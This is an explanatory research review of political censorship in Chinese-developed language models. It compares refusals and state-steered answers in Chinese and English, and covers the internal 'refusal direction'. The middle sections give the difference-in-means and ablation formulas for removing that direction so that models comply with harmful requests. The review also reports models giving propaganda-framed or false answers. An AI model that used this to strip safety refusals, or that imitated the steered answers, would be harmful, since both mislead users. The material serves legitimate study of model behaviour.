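# Political censorship in Chinese-developed language models: how it varies with the language of the question, and whether ablating refusal in one language removes it in another

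## What are model censorship, the refusal direction and directional ablation?

Many language models from Chinese developers decline to answer, or answer in the government's terms, when users ask about subjects the Chinese government restricts, such as the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Tibet, Xinjiang or criticism of Xi Jinping. The same model can behave differently in Chinese and English. Researchers have found that they can weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse by removing a single direction from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If someone computes such a direction from prompts in one language and removes it, does the censorship disappear in the other language too?

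Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put politically sensitive questions to nine models that anyone can download. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B seldom refused in Chinese, but human reviewers found government framing in 94% of its Chinese replies. GLM-4, a sister model of GLM-Z1, gave mostly accurate replies in Chinese. The Chinese set had only 16 questions, all accusatory or provocative, so the results are little guide to how often the models would respond in these ways to plainly worded questions.

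### Refusals and steered answers

Political censorship covers refusals and steered answers on subjects that the Chinese government restricts. In a refusal, the model declines to answer by apologizing, giving a canned reply or changing the subject. In a steered answer, the model responds in the government's framing and leaves out or denies key facts.

Refusals are much easier to count than steered answers, because a program can search for "I'm sorry", while recognising a steered answer takes a human or automated reader who can spot what is missing. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists the forms of evasion in recent Chinese models: state-aligned narratives, deflection to another topic, omission and outright propaganda. A simple search also misses some refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), when four Chinese models would not help in English, they mostly refused outright. In Chinese,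 they more often pointed the user to official channels or hedged so much that the answer was little help. Such replies made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English.

The balance between the two forms also varies between models. On Frank's Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-7B refused one of 16 and the later Qwen3-8B refused four. The two Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 refused none, but their answers received the highest possible score for pro-government steering. A test that counted only refusals would have ranked these newest models as the least censored. These results are somewhat uncertain because a single automated judge assigned the scores, and two of the answers from one Qwen3.5 model were short scripts close to a canned refusal. The same models gave neutral accounts when Frank asked matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings in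 place of Tiananmen, so general caution about sensitive topics does not explain the pattern.

### Why Chinese developers restrict these subjects

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "socialist core values". Developers submit a safety assessment when they file a service with regulators. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, explains how to conduct the assessment. Its appendix lists 31 risks, including a category for violations of the core values. That category covers incitement to subvert state power, harm to the country's image, separatism and the undermining of social stability, as well as terrorism and pornography.

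For the assessment, the provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and tests a random sample of 300 or more, of which the model must refuse at least 95%. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, and the model may refuse at most 5% of a sample of those. This second set has to cover China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer cannot pass by training a model to refuse every question about China. At least 90% of sampled output must also be free of all 31 risks, including harm to the national image. TC260 doesn't tell developers to train slanted answers, but requiring models to discuss Chinese history within these limits gives developers a strong incentive to do so.

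*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025, with the same refusal thresholds as the 2024 document. It adds a clause that the question banks should cover every language the service supports, "such as Chinese and English". The clause is in an appendix of reference methods, so it carries less force than the main text, but it does not exempt English. A developer therefore cannot cite the standard to explain why its model answers freely in English but refuses in Chinese.

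Developers can restrict a subject by training the model or by adding a filter, and the rules call for both. The national standard suggests fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples) with safety data that human annotators have labelled. Its 90% requirement applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so a filter alone cannot satisfy it. The standard also calls for keyword lists and automatic classifiers that check what users type, and for suspending users who keep entering prohibited input.

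The chat service applies a filter of this kind, so people who download the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, get whatever training put into them but not the filter. Models that anyone can download are called open-weight models. Research on internal directions depends on them because outsiders can read and change their activations. Tests through an online service measure the combined effect of the weights and any filter. Frank could not score several Qwen models tested this way because they returned too many errors. An extra filter could explain the errors, but there are other possible causes. A 2026 study at the NDSS security symposium examined service filters themselves.

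### How to find a refusal direction

Nearly all chat models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update and adds the update to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Each vector can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to a widely held hypothesis, models represent many concepts as directions in this space, so that a vector lying further along a direction expresses the concept more strongly.

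Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this hypothesis to refusal. They fed each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that come just after the user's text, where the model is about to begin its reply. For each layer *l* and each such token position *i*, they subtracted one average from the other:

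r(i, l) = mean of x(i, l) over harmful prompts − mean of x(i, l) over harmless prompts

Here x(i, l) is the activation at that position and layer. The technique is called difference-in-means. Averaging tends to remove details specific to single prompts, such as a mention of fraud in one and explosives in another, and keep what the harmful prompts share.

The subtraction gives one candidate vector for each combination of position and layer, so a model with 30 layers and five recorded positions would yield 150. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on separate validation prompts, 32 harmful and 32 harmless. They looked for the one that best made the model answer harmful requests when they removed it and refuse harmless ones when they added it, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. The chosen vector is the refusal direction. Because they selected it for its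 effect on refusal in the validation prompts, testing whether it matters requires fresh prompts, which they used in their main experiments.

Removing the direction is called directional ablation. Let r now have length one, and let r·x be the dot product, which measures how far the activation x extends along r. Then

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The formula subtracts from x the part that lies along r. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), their dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the part along r is (1.56, 2.08), and x′ = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of r and x′ is zero, and the part of x at right angles to r is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token position, because otherwise a later layer could add the direction back to the residual stream.

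The reverse operation is addition:

x′ = x + r

This time they added r at its original length, which is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. They added it at every token position, but only in the layer it came from. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, while addition tests whether it is enough to make the model refuse a request it would not otherwise refuse.

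### The 2024 result

Arditi and colleagues ran these tests on 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Six came from Chinese developers, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from 01.AI's Yi family. The rest were Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe text. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous when asked for three of its benefits.

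The researchers scored replies by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Because a reply without those phrases can still be incoherent or harmless, they also had a second model, Llama Guard 2, classify each reply as safe or unsafe. The effect of ablation varied between model families. On another set of 159 harmful requests, with each model's default standing instructions in place, ablation succeeded 79.2% of the time on Qwen 7B and 4.4% on the largest Llama-2 model. Much of that gap came from how strongly the Llama-2 models responded to those instructions.

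*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the original demonstration was in English. The requests also concerned harm rather than political topics. A refusal to help with fraud and a refusal to discuss 1989 might rest on the same internal signal, but the 2024 experiments did not test that.

### One direction or several

Later work supported the finding that one direction can control much of a model's refusal of harmful requests, but cast doubt on the idea that there is only one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They adjusted a vector step by step until removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests but barely changed replies to harmless prompts, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They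 then looked for whole regions of such vectors, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here consists of all the non-negative mixes of a set of perpendicular basis vectors, and each mix gives a direction that controls refusal. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension rose, especially in smaller models.

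The group found that perpendicular directions often act on the same mechanism, since ablating one changed how strongly another appeared in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. However, the search may have missed mechanisms that differ more, because the researchers optimised all these directions toward the same sample replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction.

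The direction found by subtracting harmless from harmful prompts could represent the model's recognition of harm, its decision to refuse, or a blend. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated recognition from refusal. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the tokens after it grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

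A low cosine alone is weak evidence, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of adding each direction. They asked models whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not, even though it made the model refuse when simply asked for a cake recipe. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless. With some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the model complies with a request that it still represents as harmful.

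Refusals also differ by what prompts them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds, including refusals because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer together. Steering along any of them changed behaviour in much the same way, but ablation left other components of refusal in place. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, and that several different directions each work. Even five dimensions did not reliably capture refusals in general contexts.

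Political refusals may well be a separate kind too. A political direction is the difference in mean activations between politically sensitive prompts and matched neutral ones. Frank compared it with the direction for harmful requests in five models and found the two close to perpendicular in four. In the fifth, GLM-4, their cosine in the early layers was 0.93 with questions on a narrow set of topics, but only 0.16 with a broader set. Ablating the refusal direction for harmful requests therefore may not lift political censorship. It still could, because Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can influence each other inside the network.

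### Source language, target language and transfer

The source language is the language of the prompts from which researchers compute a direction, and the target language is the language in which they test its effect. A direction transfers if ablating it reduces refusals in a target language other than its source. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the compliance rate, the share of test prompts that the model answers rather than refuses, before and after ablation. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, for harmful requests, directions transfer between many languages.

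To test transfer on political questions, a researcher might compute a direction from English questions about Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang and matched neutral questions, ablate it, and then ask the model about the same events in Chinese. If the model now answers questions it used to refuse, the direction's effect on refusal has transferred to Chinese. The researcher still has to read the answers, because the model may give a steered answer, such as the government's version of events, and that also counts as compliance.

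## Do Chinese-developed models censor more in Chinese than in English?

Most Chinese-developed models that researchers have tested in both languages censor more in Chinese than in English. The gap is clearest for steered answers, which three studies found to be roughly two and a half to four times as common in Chinese. The gap in refusals is often smaller, and in one large test the models refused slightly less in Chinese. Some models behave much the same in both languages, and three models did worse in English in a small test about Taiwan.

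### Refusals

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). Pan and Xu took their subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The questions simply requested information, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". Most models received each question in 100 separate conversations.

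Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was at most 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They first translated the English replies into Chinese to apply the same rule to both languages. By this count, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

They also put the questions in English to every model except Ernie Bot. They report that all models refused more in Chinese, although GPT-3.5 never refused in Chinese and so could not have refused less in English. For each model, the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The article charts the English refusal rates without giving the figures, but the small differences between languages imply that the Chinese models, on average, still refused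 far more often in English than the American ones did. Switching to English would have produced some of the missing answers, but not most of them.

Differences in wording may have affected this comparison. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in Chinese and then translated them, and some of the English versions are blunter. The Chinese question about the famine of 1959–61 uses the official phrase "three years of difficulty", while the English one asks about the "Great Chinese Famine". The Chinese question about 1989 refers to the "June Fourth incident", and the English one to the "protests and massacre" in Tiananmen Square. If blunt wording provokes refusals, these pairs make the language gap look smaller than it is. At least one pair works the other way. Its Chinese version asks about the "Republic of China", a name Beijing rejects for the present government in Taipei, while the English version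 asks about Taiwan.

The Chinese models refused some kinds of political questions more than others. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, followed by those about ethnic minorities and protests, and it refused few about leaders and policies. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies missed the key facts entirely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Pan and Xu compared the two languages only on refusals, so their results don't show whether false or incomplete answers were rarer in English.

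A developer who posts online as xlr8harder found a much larger gap in one model in 2025. The test, described in BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, used 50 requests for material critical of the Chinese government, such as an essay about censorship under the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most of them in English but only about half in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, also complied less often in Chinese. With 50 requests, a measured rate of one half could easily be off by ten percentage points or more, but that would not close the gap.

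The kind of request may explain why this gap was larger than Pan and Xu's. A model can describe the Great Firewall in a few neutral sentences and still decline to write an essay criticising it. If the kind of request does explain the larger gap, plain questions would reveal only part of the difference between languages. The two tests also used different models, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

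*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict both tests. The researchers gave 14 models the prompt "Tell me about [name]" for 2,371 political figures from around the world, in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V2.5 refused most often in Arabic. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 refused at similar rates in all the languages it was tested in, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese. The two Russian models refused most in Russian, which fits the idea that developers censor mainly for a domestic audience, but the Chinese models did not follow that pattern.

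However, only 57 of the 2,371 figures were born in China, so the refusal rates for each language mostly reflect questions about people whom the Chinese government has no particular reason to protect or suppress. The researchers also counted some replies as refusals when the model said it did not know the person, and a model may know fewer politicians in Arabic than in English. When they grouped replies by birthplace, Qwen and DeepSeek refused questions about people born in China more often. The main results are not broken down by both birthplace and language, so they cannot show whether questions about Chinese figures drew more refusals in Chinese.

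*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* gives another reason to separate questions about China from the rest. It tested ten models on political requests that were identical except for the place, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional one. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the place was China, an effect that an average over many countries can hide. Counting only plain refusals can also hide a language gap, since these models more often redirect or hedge in Chinese.

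### Steered answers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, measures how far a model repeats the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI asks a model a set of questions and checks its replies against a list of official talking points. The score is the average percentage of those talking points that the replies agree with. For example, a reply that agreed with one of a question's four talking points would score 25%.

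Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The score reflects agreement with talking points, not the share of answers that were censored, so the model could have scored 26% by agreeing with a few talking points in most answers or with many in a few answers. A bare refusal contains no talking points, so a model that refused every question would presumably score low.

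Kimi's behavior also varied among foreign languages. It steered its answers a little in English and hardly at all in Spanish and Arabic. If Moonshot had trained it to give the official position on certain subjects in every language, the scores should have been much closer together. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading official narratives as American models did. CAISI enlarged its question set between the two evaluations, so their scores are not directly comparable.

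For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. It was looking for Chinese official language in answers where there was less reason to expect it. The questions ranged from food and geography to press freedom, political opposition and foreign policy. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

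Anthropic's Claude rated each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced the country in question. A score of 2 meant that it had displaced much of the answer, and 3 that the answer barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. On the ten most sensitive topics, the average share of answers scoring 2 or 3 was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. The models differed widely:

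| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

These rates are for the topics on which the models inserted official positions most often, and would be lower across all 40 topics. On how a country treats its political opposition, the share rose from 23% in English to 65% in Mandarin. Questions about cuisine and geography seldom drew official positions unless they concerned Taiwan. GLM-5, which rarely inserted official positions in English, had the largest change.

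Qwen 3.5 showed almost no gap between Chinese and English, but that does not mean it is uncensored. CEIAS measured how often a model changed the subject to China, and Qwen 3.5 seldom did so when asked about other countries' internal affairs. But when asked in English about countries' policies toward Taiwan, it gave the Chinese government's position 86% of the time, more than any of the other three models. Frank, whose questions were about China itself, found heavy steering in smaller Qwen3.5 models.

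The CEIAS test has weaknesses. Each model answered each question only once in each language, a single AI judge scored the answers, and a program translated the questions into Chinese. The English and Chinese runs were almost four weeks apart. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies hosting a model. Those companies can add their own instructions or run different versions. Small scoring errors can't explain the jump from 8% to 62%, but a change in host or instructions could have contributed.

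Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, counted refusals and steered answers separately in the same replies. They tested nine open-weight models that process both pictures and text. Seven were Chinese, including four generations of Qwen, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's Pixtral. Most of the 21,708 trials asked a model to describe a picture on a sensitive subject, such as the man who blocked a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Half of the prompts were in Simplified Chinese and half in English.

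An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, checked every reply against facts that an accurate answer should include. It marked a reply as steered if the wording favoured the official account, for instance by calling the tanks a military parade. Steered answers were far more common in Chinese, but refusals were slightly less common:

| Models | Steered in Chinese | Steered in English | Refused in Chinese | Refused in English |
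|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Two other models | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

All nine models steered more often in Chinese than in English, and this held when a second judge, GPT-5.5, reassessed every reply. Yang and colleagues estimate that a Chinese prompt multiplied the odds of a steered answer by 3.7, after adjusting for the type of task and whether the model was Chinese. The two models from outside China had a similar relative increase, but from a much lower base. They steered 6.4% of the time in Chinese, about as often as the Chinese models did in English (7.1%).

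That result differs from Pan and Xu's finding that a model's origin matters much more than the language of the prompt. For steered answers, the two differences were about the same size. Models steered 16% of their replies to Chinese prompts and 6% of their replies to English ones, while Chinese-developed models steered 13% of their replies and the others 4%. The difference by origin also depended on the judge, since Chinese-developed models steered 3.2 times as often as the others by Claude's labels but only 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's. The evidence about origin is weak because only two models came from outside China, but the language comparison is stronger because each model answered in both languages.

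Even people find steered answers hard to recognise. Three human experts labelled 200 of the replies and agreed with each other much less about steering than about refusals. Claude found only 44% of the answers that most of the experts considered steered, although most of the experts agreed with 86% of the steered labels it gave. The true rates of steering are therefore probably higher than those in the table. The ratio between languages should be more reliable if the judges miss a similar share of steered answers in Chinese and in English.

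The models also censored more when the question came without a picture. When the researchers asked them to introduce a person or event by name, as an ordinary user might, the models refused 25% of the time and steered in 36.5% of replies. When the researchers showed a picture of the same subjects instead, refusals fell to 1.4% and steered answers to 9.8%. Since most of the trials used pictures, which rarely provoked a refusal in any language, the small difference in refusals between languages may not carry over to text. It can occur in text, though, since the developer Leonard Lin found that Qwen2, an older text model, refused less in Chinese than in English.

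The gap can extend to moral judgements. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked DeepSeek and four American models to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable people's conduct was in various situations, some involving corruption or government. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from the American ones when the scenario concerned institutions and the prompt was in Mandarin. The authors attribute this to political moderation, and they used English prompts and Mandarin scenarios unrelated to institutions to check that neither the model nor the language alone explained the difference. The analysis was exploratory, and a rating is more ambiguous than a talking point because DeepSeek may have learned different attitudes to officials from Chinese text without anyone training it to protect them.

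### Tests that found no gap, or more censorship in English

The press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, by contrast, concluded that changing the language does not help a user get around the censorship. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, it put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as questions in Mandarin. The chatbots either refused or gave a careful answer in line with the Chinese government's account.

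This is good evidence that Chinese chatbots can censor heavily in foreign languages, but weaker evidence that they censor equally in each language. Thirty topics in four languages would take 120 prompts, so there may have been only about one prompt per topic in each language. The conclusion also groups refusals with official answers. A refusal in Mandarin and a slanted but partly informative answer in English would therefore count the same, although the English speaker would have learned more.

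*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that some models did worse in English than in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country and who governs it. To pass, a reply had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and sovereignty, avoid Chinese government phrases such as "inalienable part" of China, and not evade the question. Refusals and answers slanted toward the Chinese government's position both counted as failures.

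DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Qwen 2.5 72B passed three in Chinese and two in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. MiniMax M2 passed five in Chinese and six in English. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max failed every question in both languages. Ko suggests that developers may have trained some models to promote the government's views to foreign readers, but calls this speculative.

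Most of these differences are of only one question. DeepSeek Chat's is larger, and Ko reports it as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the test relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few questions. DeepSeek Chat's results differed between languages on four questions, and all four favoured Chinese. If language made no difference, each question would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same language one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance.

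Ko also used Traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan, while Pan and Xu, like Yang and colleagues, used Simplified ones. The script could change the result. Ahmed and Knockel, cited by Noels and colleagues, found that Western models avoided subjects banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese. If Chinese models behave the same way, Ko's Chinese questions would provoke less censorship than the same questions in Simplified characters.

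In the CEIAS test, the four models followed the official position on various countries' policies toward Taiwan about 71% of the time in English and 95% in Mandarin. The gap is in the usual direction, but the high English rate left little room for an increase. The same limit applies to the two models that failed all of Ko's questions. They may well have given more strident answers in one language, but pass-or-fail scoring cannot show this. On subjects where a model nearly always follows the official position, a test can miss a language gap that would be obvious on less restricted subjects.

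Tone is harder still to measure. CEIAS reports that the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, investigated the rules that Alibaba's Qwen3 appeared to follow. The model produced rules that called for positive, constructive answers and no criticism on questions about China, but neutral answers on the United States, Kenya and Belgium. The rules a model produces may not be what shapes its answers. If Qwen3 did follow these rules, though, it could describe China favourably without refusing or repeating any particular slogan, and neither Pan and Xu's count nor CAISI's score would necessarily detect that.

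### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things as censorship. Suppose a model refuses to discuss the 1989 killings in English but gives the government's account in Chinese. A count of refusals would show more censorship in English, CAISI's score would show more in Chinese, and a test for any kind of censorship would show no difference. Yang and colleagues found a mild form of this pattern. They also found that a search for refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals in their data but fewer than 5% of the steered answers.

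This problem has grown across four generations of Qwen models that process images. The share of steered answers rose from 5% in Qwen2-VL to 7%, 21% and then 33% in Qwen3.5. Refusals fell from 9% in the first generation to 2% in the third, then rose to 5% in the fourth. The models also differed in size, and the newest had a different architecture, so Alibaba's political training may not be the only cause. Even so, three of the four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023, and their small language gap in refusals is weak evidence of how newer models steer their answers.

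Individual models also differ too much for one average to describe them. *R1dacted* (2025) gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 10,030 prompts collected to study censorship in DeepSeek R1, and reports that QwQ clearly refused only 13, most of them about the Tiananmen killings. A model that almost never refuses can't have a large gap in refusals between languages, though it may still have one in steered answers. DeepSeek R1, by contrast, failed all of Ko's questions in both languages. Frank's results fall between these extremes, since six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered their answers in Chinese.

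Testing the weights instead of an online service can matter as much as the choice of model. In 2024, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* compared Chinese models on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, with the same companies' services for users in China. Alibaba's Qianwen (the Chinese name for Qwen) and Baichuan gave different answers on the two platforms, and different answers in English and Chinese. They sometimes changed position when asked the same question again in the same language. DeepSeek was more consistent and followed the official line on both platforms. Tests that use a single answer in each language, as several of those above do, can therefore make ordinary variation look like a language gap.

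Service filters can also affect the results. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max whether Taiwan is a country, the service returned an error instead of a reply, which suggests that a filter had blocked the question. Pan and Xu collected their main data through developer interfaces, but they also tried the consumer services by hand. On Ernie Bot, some questions triggered a message suggesting a change of subject, and the service then erased the earlier conversation. A filter that relies on a list of Chinese keywords could create a language gap even when the model behind it answers both versions, while a filter that covers both languages could hide a real difference in the model. Such a filter might explain the near-identical answers that Reporters Without Borders received from chatbots, but its results cannot show whether the similarity came from a filter or from the models themselves.

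Some of the language gap must come from the models' weights rather than from filters, because Yang and colleagues tested publicly released weights and still found more steering in Chinese in all nine models. The gap in those models was in steered answers, not refusals, so a method that only stops a model from refusing might leave most of it in place.

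## Why does the language of the question change the answer?

The language gap probably has more than one cause. Models learn from Chinese text that the government has already censored. Developers then train them to avoid or reframe certain subjects, and chat services block some questions and answers. Each of these could make a model answer differently in Chinese, but their effects should be distinguishable.

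If censored training text causes the gap, it should appear in any model trained on a lot of Chinese text, including American ones. It should already exist in the base model, which has only been trained to predict text. It should mostly take the form of slanted or incomplete answers rather than refusals, because a model learns what to say about a subject from news articles but doesn't learn to refuse from them.

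Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, which teaches it the kinds of reply they want. If post-training causes the gap between languages, the gap should be larger in the chat model than in its base model, and larger in Chinese-developed models than in others. A model might also refuse to state facts in Chinese that it readily states in English.

A service filter should produce abrupt blocks online, and these should vanish when someone runs the downloaded model.

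### Censored text in the training data

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, compared Chinese written in Simplified and Traditional characters. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where online censorship has been much lighter, use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, so translation differences cannot explain a difference in the answers.

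The researchers tested seven American models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked each to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including keywords blocked on Chinese platforms and the names of political prisoners. For comparison, they also asked about 491 random nouns. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned some recent tension with Han Chinese. When asked in Traditional characters, it described concentration camps and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

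To compare thousands of replies, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored mainland encyclopedia, from those in Chinese Wikipedia. It also distinguished Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* with 91% accuracy. For four of the seven models, the classifier labelled significantly more replies as resembling censored text when the prompt was in Simplified characters. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also differed between scripts on the random nouns, so something other than censorship may explain its result. Anthropic's two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with many Traditional replies but almost no Simplified ones labelled this way.

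Refusals did not fit the explanation either. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, but training on censored mainland text would not obviously make a model refuse more often in the script used in Taiwan. Their evidence for the influence of training data therefore comes from the answers the models did give.

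Ahmed and colleagues also asked the questions in English and told the models to reply in either Simplified or Traditional Chinese. Some of the difference between scripts remained, though it should have disappeared if only the language of the question mattered. Traditional replies were significantly more opinionated than Simplified ones in six models, compared with four when the questions were in Chinese. The classifier found the expected difference in three models instead of four, and two of those three also differed on the random nouns. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that asking in English reduces the bias in most models, but that the language of the reply matters too. Their measures are too inconsistent to show how large the reduction is. Most other tests get English replies to English questions, so they cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reply's.

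Companies rarely publish their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues could not check what the models were trained on. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for Chinese documents that shared distinctive wording with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. State media can therefore make up a large part of a model's training data about Chinese politics even when it is a small part of the data overall.

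Commercial models also seem to have been trained on such text. When the researchers gave them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed 3% to 10% correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary web pages. Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes an experiment that continued training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on different collections of documents to test whether state-coordinated media can change a model's answers. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about Chinese politics more favourably to the government than the original model did in about 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had a weaker effect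 in the same direction. The change also spread to other languages, most strongly to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese. Because the effect varies by language, Chinese propaganda can make a model more favourable to Beijing in every language and still leave a gap between its Chinese and English answers.

The experiment shows that training text is enough to produce this kind of gap, but not how much of the gap in commercial models comes from such text. Llama was trained on the extra articles in concentrated form after its general training, and they might have less influence when mixed with billions of other documents.

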